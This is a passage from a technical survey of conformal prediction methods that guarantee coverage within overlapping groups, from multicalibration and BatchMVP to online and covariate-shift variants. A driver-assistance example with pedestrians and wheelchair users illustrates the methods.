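The corrections so far were computed from the true distribution of scores, but a developer has only a sample. Corrections fitted to a sample tend to cover new cases slightly less well. This happens even with a single group. With 50 calibration scores, any threshold between the 45th and the 46th smallest minimises pinball loss, but the 45th covers only 45/51 of new cases on average, or 88.2%. Split conformal prediction avoids the shortfall by using the 46th. Overlapping groups have no single ranking of scores, so the same fix of moving up one place is not available.

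Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) solve this in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* by including the new case in the regression. Its true label is unknown, so they try each possible label, much as in the hypothesis tests used for separate calibration.

1. For a new input x and a candidate label y, compute the score s(x, y).
2. Add this score to the n calibration scores and fit the group corrections to all n + 1 cases.
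3. Admit y to the prediction set if its score is no larger than the fitted threshold at x.

With "all cases" as the only group, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that y is the true label, and let N be the number of the n + 1 cases that belong to a given group. Raising the group's correction by ε adds αε to the loss for every case at or below its threshold and subtracts (1 − α)ε for every case above it. Since the corrections already minimise the loss, the total decrease can't exceed the total increase, so at least (1 − α)N of the cases are at or below their thresholds. The fit treated the new case the same way as the others, so it is equally likely to be any of the N, and its chance of being covered is at least 1 − α. This argument holds for any sample size and doesn't need the scores to vary continuously.

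Lowering the correction instead gives an upper bound. It shows that at most (1 − α)N cases are strictly below their thresholds. Any further covered cases lie exactly on their thresholds, and if the scores vary continuously, a fit with |G| corrections can pass through at most |G| scores. Coverage of a group with share P(G) of the population therefore lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + |G| / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

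where |G| is the number of groups. With 20 groups and n + 1 = 10,000, coverage can exceed the target by at most 2 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of the data. In a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 20 points. Since 90% plus 20 is more than 100%, the upper bound says nothing about such a group, and its intervals could be far too wide without violating the theorem. The lower bound of 90% holds for both. A randomised version of the method removes the excess and gives exactly 90% in every group, even without continuity.

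The upper bound depends on the number of independent corrections, which can be smaller than the number of groups. In one simulation, Gibbs and colleagues used a single feature between 0 and 5 and defined a group for every interval that begins and ends at a multiple of 0.5. Each of these 55 intervals is made up of some of the same ten intervals of length 0.5, so ten corrections are enough for all 55 groups.

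Gibbs and colleagues also compared their method with plain quantile regression, which is fitted without the new case, on simulated data with one group for each feature. Plain quantile regression clearly under-covered when the number of features was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration examples, while their method's coverage stayed close to 90%. A developer with 20 groups and 200 to 400 calibration examples would be in that range.

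This protection takes extra computation. Plain quantile regression fits the corrections once, and each new image then needs only a few additions. Including the new case requires solving a new regression problem for each image. Gibbs and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that avoids trying every possible score, but this may still be too slow for a system that has to react within milliseconds. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. In the simulations, coverage varied little from one calibration set to the next, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

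### Reweighted inputs

The method also guarantees coverage for some populations that differ from the calibration data. Suppose the groups are "all images", "night" and "rain", and that in winter each kind of night image becomes three times as common relative to daytime images. Winter coverage is then a weighted average of overall coverage and night coverage. Both are at least 90%, so winter coverage is too, even if the developer never learns how common night images have become.

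A reweighting multiplies the frequency of each input x by a nonnegative factor w(x). Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage remains at least 1 − α for every such w that is a weighted sum of group indicators, functions equal to 1 inside a group and 0 outside it. This guarantee assumes that the label probabilities for each input stay the same.

If only rainy nights become more common, the guarantee fails, because no weighted sum of these three indicators is nonzero only on rainy nights. In the distance example, a system used only on rainy nights would have 85% coverage.

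The functions can also be more general than group indicators. In another simulation, Gibbs and colleagues replaced the groups with five bell-shaped curves, each giving more weight to one part of the input range, and coverage was again correct under the reweightings they tested. But if the class of functions allows as many free corrections as there are cases, the fitted curve passes through every score, and the prediction set contains every possible value. Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalize complicated functions when they use a very rich class. Coverage may then deviate from 90%, but the method estimates by how much for any given reweighting, and in their simulation the estimates matched the measured coverage. *SpeedCP* (2025) presents a faster way to compute this version.

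### Groups defined by labels or hidden attributes

So far, only features have defined the groups, but a group such as "pedestrians at night" also depends on the label. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends quantile regression to such groups. The method is named after Wassily Kandinsky, whose overlapping circles contrast with Mondrian's separate rectangles.

The threshold now depends on the candidate label as well as the input. For a picture taken on a rainy night, the threshold for "pedestrian" includes the corrections for pedestrians, night and rain, and the threshold for "car" replaces the pedestrian correction with the one for cars. The prediction set includes every label whose score is no larger than its threshold. As in separate calibration, building the set doesn't require knowing the true label.

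Membership can also be fractional. A developer may want coverage for images taken through a dirty lens, although the vehicle can't detect the dirt. The earlier solution used the largest threshold among the groups an image might belong to. Kandinsky conformal prediction instead multiplies each group's correction by the probability that the image belongs to that group. If an image has a 30% chance of coming from a dirty lens, it gets 30% of the dirty-lens correction.

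At the minimum of the pinball loss, the average of

P(dirty lens | x, y) · (1 if covered, 0 if not, minus 0.9)

is zero. Once x and y are fixed, whether the set covers y doesn't depend on the dirt. Averaging with these probabilities therefore gives the same result as averaging over the images that really came from dirty lenses, so coverage among those images is 90%. The proof assumes that the developer knows the probabilities. In practice a second model has to estimate them from examples in which someone recorded the hidden attribute, and errors in this model carry over into the coverage.

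Kandinsky conformal prediction fits its corrections once and offers a high-confidence guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, coverage in every group G is within

(1/P(G)) · [C·√(|G|/n) + |G|/n + max(α, 1 − α)·√(2 ln(4/δ)/n)]

of 1 − α, where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. In the earlier bound by Jung and colleagues, the error shrank roughly in proportion to n^(−1/4), so halving it took about 16 times as much. Their bound also required that scores not cluster too tightly. Bairaktari and colleagues cite a known lower bound to show that no method can improve on the 1/√n rate. In the same year, Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, also found that plain quantile regression on held-out data is optimal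 in this sense.

The bound is too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes, even though its rate is optimal. With 10,000 calibration examples, 20 groups, δ = 0.05 and a group that makes up 10% of the data, the terms without C already add up to about 29 percentage points. The actual error is probably far smaller, since realised coverage after separate calibration on 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 1 point. A developer who needs a figure for a particular system would do better to measure coverage in each group on fresh data.

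Bairaktari and colleagues also describe a version that includes the new case in the fit, as Gibbs and colleagues do. Its average error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. A straightforward implementation needs a separate regression for every candidate label, which means 1,000 regressions for a single ImageNet photograph.

They tested the single-fit version on two tasks, using 100 random splits of the data for each. One task was to predict people's incomes from US Census data for 31 states, aiming for 90% coverage in each state without knowing a person's state at prediction time. Each state contributed 4,000 people to the calibration set. On average, Kandinsky conformal prediction deviated less from the target than either a shared threshold or the most cautious threshold. It also had the smallest gap between the best-covered and worst-covered states, though this gap widened for all methods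 as the number of states grew. Since nobody in the data belongs to two states, this experiment tests hidden membership but not overlap.

Coverage was slightly better when the membership model estimated a person's state from their predicted and true income than when it used all their features, because the model had less to learn. But with only the two incomes, the intervals became longer as more states were added, which didn't happen with all the features.

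The other task was to detect toxic comments on news articles. Each of the 16 overlapping groups combined one of eight demographic attributes that a comment may mention, such as a gender or a religion, with one of two labels, toxic or not. With an average of 250 calibration examples per group, a separate threshold for each label worked best. With an average above 500, Kandinsky conformal prediction had the smallest average deviation. It kept improving with more data, but the per-label thresholds did not, because they do not depend on the demographic attributes. Coverage was most accurate in groups with more than 2,000 examples.

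*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also allows the group to be hidden at the time of use, and its method changes the shape of the prediction set as well as its size. If a system predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, the set is an area on the road. A threshold can only enlarge or shrink this area, but the method can also stretch and rotate it, for example along the direction of walking. It looks for the shape that minimizes the worst weighted coverage error across the groups. The theorems compare this error with the smallest that any shape in the chosen family can achieve, so they don't guarantee 90% coverage if the family fits the data badly. For K overlapping groups, the theory also requires weights for every combination of memberships that occurs, and there may be up to 2^K combinations.

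### Fitting first and correcting afterwards

Using the most cautious threshold gives an exact guarantee but wide intervals. A single quantile regression gives narrower intervals, but the guarantee becomes approximate. Aldirawi and Guo combine the two methods.

1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. Fit the group corrections to the first part by quantile regression.
3. In the second part, subtract each case's fitted threshold from its score, so that a positive result means that the fit would have missed the case.
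4. Calibrate each group separately on these differences, with the usual ranks.
5. For a new input, give each candidate label its fitted threshold plus the largest cutoff among the groups it would belong to.

Coverage in each group is at least 90% on average, however badly the regression fits, because it was fitted without the second part of the data. If the fit is good, taking the largest cutoff makes the thresholds only slightly larger than necessary. In the distance example, the original thresholds for night and rain were 8.4 and 9.6 metres, and the rain threshold was too high for rainy days. After the developer subtracts the regression's values of 7.4, 3.8 and 10.2 metres in the three conditions, the cutoff is zero for both groups, so those values become the final thresholds. Aldirawi and Guo prove that coverage converges to exactly the target as the amount of data grows, if the fitted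 regression converges and some regularity conditions hold.

This method works for groups defined by labels and needs no new regression when it is used. But it needs enough data for both parts, with at least nine examples of every group in the second.

Deng and colleagues also use a second sample. They first calibrate a separate set predictor on each group alone. A multi-group learning algorithm then uses the second sample to build a single predictor whose miscoverage in every group is almost as low as that of the best starting predictor for that group. The excess is at most on the order of √(ln(|G|²/δ)/n_G), where n_G is the number of examples in the second sample that belong to the group. This bound requires no assumption about how smoothly the scores vary.

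For small groups it is also more favourable than the bound for Kandinsky conformal prediction. In a group with 1% of 10,000 examples, 1/√n_G is 0.1, while the corresponding factor 1/(P(G)·√n) is 1. However, the learning algorithm counts only omissions of the true label and ignores the size of the sets. If all the starting predictors use the same score with different thresholds, the one with the largest threshold has the lowest miscoverage in every group. The guarantee does not prevent the algorithm from choosing that predictor for every case, which would make the sets at least as large as under the most cautious threshold.

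### Guarantees and computing costs

The table compares the methods at a 90% target. "On average" means averaged over possible calibration sets, and "with high confidence" means for most of those sets.

| Method | What can define a group | Coverage in each group | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration of every combination | Features and labels | At least 90% on average | One ranking per combination |
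| Most cautious threshold | Features and labels | At least 90% on average | One ranking per group |
| BatchGCP | Features | Close to 90% with high confidence, if scores vary smoothly | One regression |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Features | At least 90% on average | A new regression for each input |
| Kandinsky | Features, labels and probabilities of membership | Close to 90% with high confidence | One regression |
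| Aldirawi and Guo | Features and labels | At least 90% on average | One regression and one ranking per group |
| Multi-group learning | Features | Not far below 90% with high confidence | One ranking per group and one run of the learning algorithm |

A guarantee of "close to 90%" allows coverage slightly below the target, which may not be enough for a developer who has promised at least 90%. The developer can aim for a higher level, but the formulas are too loose to show how much higher, so they have to estimate the margin from test data. If they want a firm lower bound on average coverage and have to react quickly to each input, Aldirawi and Guo's method seems best. If data are too scarce to split but there is plenty of time, as in a medical laboratory, including the new case in the regression makes more sense.

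BatchGCP has a relative called BatchMVP, which also makes coverage correct among the cases that receive the same threshold.

### Coverage without a list of groups

All of these methods guarantee coverage only for the groups that are listed. The crude remedy described earlier, raising the overall coverage target, guarantees it for every group above a chosen size. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous features, no method that gives this guarantee for all distributions can do essentially better, because its intervals must be about as long, on average, as those the crude remedy could achieve with full knowledge of the distribution.

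Some collections of groups, such as "all images within some distance of a given image", are larger than a short list but don't include every possible group. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. If this is small compared with the number of examples in a group, the most cautious (largest) threshold gives intervals nearly as short as if the developer knew every group's true threshold, even when the collection is infinite. However, finding the largest threshold may take too long.

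If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2 for n labelled examples, even this restricted guarantee is no easier to achieve than the one for all groups. For neighbourhoods defined by distance, the VC dimension is the number of features plus one. With a million pixel values per image and 10,000 labelled images, the VC dimension is about 50 times the 2n + 2 threshold, so the developer would have to measure similarity by a few features instead.

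*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) addresses a problem with standard conformal prediction, which tends to miss the true label when the classifier is confident and wrong. The method reduces each image to two numbers. The first is the classifier's confidence, which is its highest softmax output. The second is a trust score, which is the distance from the image to the nearest training example of any class except the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. A low score suggests that the prediction is wrong. The method then uses the approach of Gibbs and colleagues to aim for 90% coverage at every level of confidence and trust.

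In tests on ImageNet, Places365 and long-tailed versions of both, this generally made coverage more even across classes and other subgroups. On photographs of skin conditions, it improved coverage across skin types without any record of the patients' skin type.

But the guarantee applies only to ranges of confidence and trust, so the sets could still omit the true label for every wheelchair user if wheelchair users were rare in each range.

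## Multicalibration and coverage at each threshold

Coverage in a group is an average over all its cases, so it can be correct even when coverage is too high at some thresholds and too low at others. In the distance example, BatchGCP gave exactly 90% coverage at night and in rain, but none of its three thresholds had 90% coverage. A stricter requirement is correct coverage within every group at every threshold. This idea comes from multicalibration, a similar requirement in research on fair probability estimates.

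### Calibration within groups

Suppose a driver-assistance system estimates the probability that a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road. It encounters 800 adults, of whom 200 step out, and 200 children, of whom 100 do. If the system estimates 30% for everyone, it is calibrated overall, because 300 of the 1,000 pedestrians step out, but it underestimates the rate among children, which is 50%.

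In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues try to prevent a learning algorithm from neglecting a group in this way. They use the following definitions, where ε is the tolerated error.

- A predictor is accurate in expectation on a group if its average prediction there is within ε of the average true probability.
- It is calibrated on a group if the same holds among members who receive the same prediction, for every predicted value. Up to a share ε of the group is exempt.
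- It is multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group in a list. The groups may overlap.

Later papers call a predictor multiaccurate if it is accurate in expectation on every group in the list, which is a much weaker property than multicalibration. Suppose the system estimates 25% for every adult, 30% for half of the children and 70% for the other half. If 70 of the 100 children with the low estimate step out, and 30 of the 100 with the high estimate do, the system is multiaccurate, because its average estimate for children is 50% and half of them step out. But its estimates are the wrong way round for the two halves, which multicalibration would not allow.

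Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the groups on the list. Estimating 25% for every adult and 50% for every child can satisfy it for these two groups, even if half of the children are visibly running towards the road. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that calibration on every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. They therefore suggest listing all sufficiently large groups that a simple computation can identify, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes.

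Their algorithm starts with an estimate of 50% for everyone. It looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts those predictions by the difference, and repeats. If the predictions are off by e on average, the shift reduces their mean squared error by e², so the process has to end. For the same reason, multicalibration need not make an existing predictor less accurate.

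### From probabilities to thresholds

A threshold is also a prediction. With a 90% target, it estimates the value that 90% of scores don't exceed. Jung and colleagues therefore apply the same idea to thresholds and require

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X in g, f(X) = v) = 1 − α for every group g and every threshold v,

where f(X) is the threshold for input X. They call this multivalid coverage. BatchGCP, which makes only the average coverage of each group correct, is the counterpart of a multiaccurate predictor.

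Without the condition on thresholds, a useless method can meet the coverage target. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of "cheating" that returns the full set of labels 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. If the choice is random, coverage is 90% in every group, including groups that nobody specified. Checking coverage at each threshold reveals the problem, because the full set requires the highest threshold, which has 100% coverage, and the empty set requires the lowest, which has 0%.

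The user of a classifier sees a set of labels, not a threshold, and the same threshold can produce both {car} and {car, pedestrian}. Coverage of 90% at that threshold therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the {car} sets contain the true label. Coverage given the threshold is closer to coverage given the prediction when the prediction is an estimate plus or minus the threshold, because the threshold then determines the width of the interval. *PICPIs* (2026) aims for correct coverage given the predicted interval itself.

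### BatchMVP, step by step

BatchMVP, Jung and colleagues' algorithm for multivalid coverage, assumes scores between 0 and 1 and uses a grid of m possible thresholds. A cell is the set of cases in one group that have the same threshold.

1. Start with any rule that gives each input a threshold, and round the thresholds to the grid.
2. For each cell, square the difference between its coverage and 1 − α, and multiply the result by the cell's share of all cases. This is the cell's weighted error.
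3. If the weighted errors of each group's cells add up to at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, take the cell with the largest weighted error and shift its threshold to bring its coverage as close as possible to 1 − α. Go back to step 2.

In the earlier distance example, errors are up to 8 metres on dry nights, 4 on rainy days and 12 on rainy nights. We start every threshold at 1 metre and ignore the rounding.

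| Round | Cell shifted | Dry nights | Rainy days | Rainy nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 1 | Night, 1.0 m | 8.4 m | 1.0 m | 8.4 m |
| 2 | Rain, 1.0 m | 8.4 m | 3.6 m | 8.4 m |
| 3 | Rain, 8.4 m | 8.4 m | 3.6 m | 10.8 m |
| 4 | Night, 8.4 m | 7.2 m | 3.6 m | 10.8 m |

After four rounds, coverage is 90% in all three conditions, including rainy nights, where BatchGCP reached only 85%. The average threshold is 7.2 metres, the same as with BatchGCP.

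The algorithm corrected rainy nights only because they ended up with their own threshold. If all three conditions had the same threshold, with coverage of 95% on dry nights, 100% on rainy days and 80% on rainy nights, both groups would have 90% coverage at that threshold. The algorithm would stop without correcting rainy nights. To be sure of coverage on an overlap between groups, the developer still has to list the overlap as its own group.

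### Why the algorithm stops

A shift can undo an earlier one. Round 1 gave the night group exactly 90% coverage, but round 3 moved the rainy nights to another threshold and left the dry nights with 100% coverage. The algorithm can't cycle, however, because every shift lowers the average pinball loss, which BatchGCP also minimises.

If a cell has 70% coverage, raising its threshold slightly lowers its average loss at a rate of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 per unit. This rate shrinks to zero as coverage approaches 90%. If coverage can rise by at most ρ per unit of threshold, the threshold has to rise by at least 0.2/ρ to reach 90%. The loss therefore falls by at least 0.2²/(2ρ), the area of a right triangle with legs 0.2 and 0.2/ρ. In general, a shift lowers the overall loss by at least the cell's weighted error divided by 2ρ, apart from a small amount for rounding.

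If the algorithm hasn't stopped, some group's weighted errors add up to more than ε over at most m thresholds, so the largest of these errors is more than ε/m. Jung and colleagues choose m = 8ρ²/ε and show that each round lowers the loss by at least ε²/(32ρ³). The loss starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most 32ρ³/ε² rounds.

The limit ρ on how tightly scores can cluster is necessary. If all cases had the same score, any fixed threshold would cover either all of them or none. Achieving 90% coverage would then require switching between thresholds at random, which the condition on thresholds does not allow. The developer can avoid the problem by adding a little random noise to the scores.

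### Error bounds and sample sizes

When the algorithm stops, the coverage of a cell with share P of all cases differs from 1 − α by at most

√(ε/P).

The bound loosens as the cell gets rarer. With ε = 0.0001, it is 2 percentage points for a cell with 25% of the cases, 10 points for one with 1%, and 100 points for one with 0.01%, which places no limit on that cell's coverage.

All this assumes that the algorithm knows the true coverage of every cell. With a sample of independent draws, Jung and colleagues prove a high-confidence guarantee. To ensure that BatchMVP stops within 8ρ³/ε² rounds with a coarser grid, their theorem requires at least

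92,928 · [ln(128ρ³/(ε²δ)) + (8ρ³/ε²) · ln(ρ⁴|G|/ε²)] · max(ρ⁴/(4ε⁴), ρ⁶/ε⁴)

calibration examples, where |G| is the number of groups. The smallest possible ρ is 1, which means evenly spread scores. Even then, 20 groups with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 would need about nine billion billion examples. And ε = 0.01 is a lenient setting that allows an error of 20 points in a cell with a quarter of the cases.

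In practice, BatchMVP needed only 46 rounds on average in one experiment and 11 in another. Jung and colleagues also prove a bound that uses the actual number of rounds, but even this bound exceeds the largest possible error for the experiment with 46 rounds and 15,000 calibration examples, whatever ε the developer chooses. The theorems show that the method works with enough data, but not how well it works with a sample of realistic size.

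Much of this looseness comes from the proof and the algorithm rather than the task. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the best method needs about 1/ε³ examples to keep the average absolute error to at most ε when the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². The multicalibration result covers probabilities, as well as quantiles of scores that don't cluster too tightly. For a squared error much like the one in BatchMVP, the best method needs about 1/ε^1.5 examples, whereas the formula above grows roughly as 1/ε⁶. Halving ε would therefore multiply the number of examples by about 3 with the best method, but by about 64 according to the formula.

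When the list of groups is short and fixed, the developer can avoid needing extra examples as ε shrinks by dividing the data into all combinations of the groups and estimating each one separately. This takes about 1/ε² examples, times a factor of up to 2^|G|. Multiaccuracy also needs only about 1/ε² examples, even when the list is long, according to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022).

A developer may also want to know how large the errors are when they exceed the threshold. Predicting this as well as the threshold takes more examples. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that multicalibrating a quantile together with the average outcome beyond it takes about 1/ε⁴ examples.

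### Two experiments

Jung and colleagues compared BatchMVP with BatchGCP, with a shared threshold and with the most cautious threshold, all at a 90% target. Their synthetic data had ten binary features, each defining two groups, for a total of 20 overlapping groups. Each feature that was present added noise to the outcome, some much more than others. In each of 50 runs, they trained a regression model on 5,000 examples, calibrated on 15,000 and tested on 20,000.

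BatchGCP had almost exactly the target coverage in every group, and BatchMVP was off by up to 1 percentage point. The shared threshold covered the noisy groups too rarely and the others too often, while the most conservative threshold over-covered nearly all groups. At individual thresholds, BatchMVP had large errors only in rare cells, as the bound predicts, whereas the shared and most conservative thresholds had large errors even in common cells.

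BatchGCP did almost as well as BatchMVP at individual thresholds, although it has no guarantee there. This is probably because each feature added its own amount to the variance of the noise, so a sum of group corrections came close to the right threshold for most combinations of features. In the distance example, the effects of night and rain don't simply add.

The other experiment used US Census data to predict incomes in the ten largest states, with five racial groups and two sexes as the overlapping groups. In California, BatchMVP's group coverage was almost as accurate as BatchGCP's, and BatchMVP had lower error at individual thresholds in every group. If a developer needs only group coverage, these results favour BatchGCP, which is simpler and at least as accurate.

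Neither experiment tested rare groups. Each synthetic group contained about half of the data, or 7,500 calibration examples, and the census experiment left out the four racial categories with the fewest people.

### What multicalibration adds for a rare group

If a group has enough data, multivalid coverage prevents its narrow intervals from being less reliable than its wide ones. This matters because a narrow interval is more likely to lead to a decision. A driving system may not brake if it locates a pedestrian to within 2 metres, but it has to be careful if it can locate them only to within 10 metres. With only a 90% group coverage guarantee, the narrow intervals could fail 30% of the time if the wide ones almost never did.

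A rare group may not have enough calibration data to estimate coverage at each threshold. Suppose 50 of 10,000 calibration images belong to a group, and BatchMVP gives them ten different thresholds. Each threshold then applies to five of the group's images on average. With five images, measured coverage can be 80% or 100% but not 90%, and either figure is a poor estimate of the true coverage.

BatchMVP can also stop while a rare group has no coverage at all. If a group makes up 0.5% of all cases and none of them are covered, its weighted errors add up to 0.005 × 0.9², or about 0.004, which BatchMVP would accept with ε = 0.01. To keep the group's coverage within 5 points of the target, the developer would need an ε of about 0.00001. Because the error weights each group by its share of all cases, a developer who uses BatchMVP has to set ε with the rarest group in mind.

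Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error relative to the size of the group, but their algorithm then needs more data when groups are small. If the smallest group has share γ, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ^1.5, so a group that is a hundred times rarer requires a thousand times as many. They acknowledge that multicalibration may give no meaningful guarantee for a group with too few examples or with features that reveal too little about its members.

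BatchMVP can't guarantee coverage for a class such as wheelchair users either, because its groups, like those of BatchGCP, depend only on the features.

### Predictions in sequence

Bastani and colleagues developed an earlier version of the method for predictions made one after another. In each round, the algorithm, called MVP, receives an input, sets a threshold and then receives the true label. The data need not be exchangeable and can even be chosen by an adversary who knows all previous rounds, as long as the scores don't cluster too tightly. The model can keep training on all past data, so the method needs no separate calibration set.

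MVP divides the thresholds into ranges and keeps a tally for every group and range that shows whether coverage has been too high or too low. For a new input, it combines the tallies of all the input's groups. If coverage has been too low in every range, it uses the highest threshold, and if coverage has been too high in every range, it uses the lowest. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring ranges with opposite errors and chooses at random between two almost identical thresholds on either side of their border. These thresholds nearly always both cover the true label or both miss it. The same outcome would improve one range's tally but worsen the other's, so MVP sets the probabilities to make the two effects cancel on average.

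Bastani and colleagues showed the benefit of checking each threshold in an extreme test. They used 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5. Because each score was higher than all earlier ones, split conformal prediction would have covered none of them. The test compared MVP with adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès that raises the threshold after every miss and lowers it after every hit. Adaptive conformal inference kept its overall coverage on target by using the highest threshold most of the time and occasionally missing, much like the cheating strategy. Its intervals averaged 1.839 in width, compared with 0.526 for MVP. Intervals just wide enough to cover every score would have averaged 0.5.

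In learning theory, an algorithm has no regret if its total pinball loss is no higher than that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that this doesn't guarantee coverage. In its example, the coverage target is 50%, the scores alternate between 0.5 and 1, and the thresholds alternate between 0.4 and 0.9. Each threshold is 0.1 below the score, so coverage is zero. The algorithm still has no regret, because even a best fixed threshold, such as 0.75, is off by 0.25 every time and has a higher loss.

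Coverage follows from a stricter condition called no swap regret, which compares the algorithm with the best replacement for each threshold it used. The algorithm in the example fails this condition because replacing 0.4 with 0.5 would have lowered the loss. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that no swap regret is equivalent to correct coverage at each threshold if scores are spread smoothly enough.

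They also propose a simpler algorithm, GCACI, which guarantees coverage in each group but not at each threshold. Like BatchGCP, it has one correction per group. After a miss, it raises the correction for every group that contains the case, and after a hit, it lowers them by a ninth as much if the target is 90%. In their experiments, it reached the target faster than MVP, which didn't fully converge for some of the smaller groups.

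The proven bound is again weak for rare groups. With 20 groups and the step size that Ramalingam and colleagues recommend, the bound on the coverage error after a million rounds is 4.2 percentage points for a group with 10% of the cases, but 85 points for one with 0.5%. They found that the errors shrank much faster than the bound in their experiments, but could not prove that this always happens.

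These guarantees concern long-run frequencies, not the probability that the next set contains the true label. A system could miss the true label for 100 consecutive cases in a group and still reach 90% coverage over 1,000 cases. *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) therefore also reports the longest run of misses when it tests variants of GCACI on 50 groups.

The methods also need feedback after every prediction. For MVP and GCACI, this feedback only has to indicate whether the set contained the true label, but a driver-assistance system rarely receives even that. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that methods for arbitrary sequences usually assume the true label is revealed in every round, and develops a method for cases where it is revealed only if the set contains it. *Adaptive Conformal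 Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) deals with labels that arrive late.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a method that needs to see each label only with some fixed probability, so people could check a random sample of cases. Rare groups would still get few labels. If people check 1% of a million cases, a group that makes up 0.5% of the cases gets about 50 labels.

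## When deployment data differ from calibration data

Sequential methods can keep correcting a threshold after deployment if someone keeps supplying true labels, but most developers calibrate once and rely on the result. A guarantee for a class or group depends only on the scores within it, so it still holds if that class or group becomes more or less common. It can fail if the kinds of cases within it change.

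### Which guarantee survives which change

Suppose the driver-assistance system moves to a hospital district, where 50% of road users are cars, 40% are pedestrians and 10% are wheelchair users. Images of each class look the same as before, so this is an example of label shift. A shared threshold still covers 91% of cars, 86% of pedestrians and no wheelchair users, but its average coverage falls from 90% to 80%. Separate thresholds still cover 90% of each class, and therefore 90% of any mix. High-confidence guarantees also still hold, because a class's realised coverage depends only on its threshold and its scores.

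Changes in group proportions are also harmless if each group has its own threshold and the distribution of cases within each group stays the same. With a single threshold per class, however, coverage can change when the mix of groups within the class changes. For example, a pedestrian threshold might cover 95% of pedestrians by day and 70% at night. If 20% of pedestrians are out at night, coverage of the class is 90%. If that share rises to half in winter, coverage falls to 82.5%. A developer who calibrates "pedestrians by day" and "pedestrians at night" separately keeps 90% coverage in both. If all night images share a single threshold, their coverage guarantee still holds when nights get longer, but not when the mix of classes at night changes.

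No choice of existing cells helps when the images within a cell change. Suppose 10% of the wheelchair users in the calibration population have powered chairs, and the threshold covers 96% of people in manual chairs but only 36% of those in powered ones. Coverage of the class is then 90%, but it falls to 66% in a city where half of the chairs are powered. A new camera or heavy rain can also lower coverage, even without any new subtype. With a threshold of 0.98, the label "wheelchair user" enters the set if the model's output for it is at least 0.02. If rain halves all these outputs, the label drops out of the set for every wheelchair user whose output was between 0.02 and 0.04. If those people were 15% of the class, coverage drops from 90% to 75%.

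### Weighting examples by their inputs

If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the deployment data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the distribution of inputs changes but the label probabilities for any given input do not. Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration example by the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more common input x is in deployment than in calibration.

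1. Compute w for every calibration input and for the new input.
2. Divide these n + 1 numbers by their sum, so that they add up to one.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their weights until the total reaches 1 − α. The score at which this happens is the threshold. If the total never gets that far, the threshold is infinite.

The proof adapts the rank argument. When the calibration examples and the new one are shuffled together, the probability that example i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ), rather than equal for all examples. The weighted threshold accounts for this. The threshold can be infinite for an unusual input. At a 90% target, this happens if the input's weight is more than 10% of the total.

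Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data so that some frequencies and airflow conditions became more common. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

The developer needs to know w only up to a constant factor and can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is p/(1 − p). Estimated weights gave 91.0% coverage in the wing experiment, but those data had only five features, and estimating a density ratio for camera images is much harder. Weighting also fails for inputs that never occur in the calibration population, such as a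 new type of wheelchair, because there are no calibration examples of them to weight.

Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

In the wing experiment, weighted coverage varied across splits as much as ordinary coverage did with a calibration set of the effective size. If the label probabilities for each input stay the same, a developer can also apply the weights within each class to keep class-conditional coverage. Suppose 40 of the 50 wheelchair users were photographed by day and 10 at night, and night images need six times the weight of day images. The effective size is then 100²/400 = 25, which is below the 29 examples required for 95% confidence in 90% coverage.

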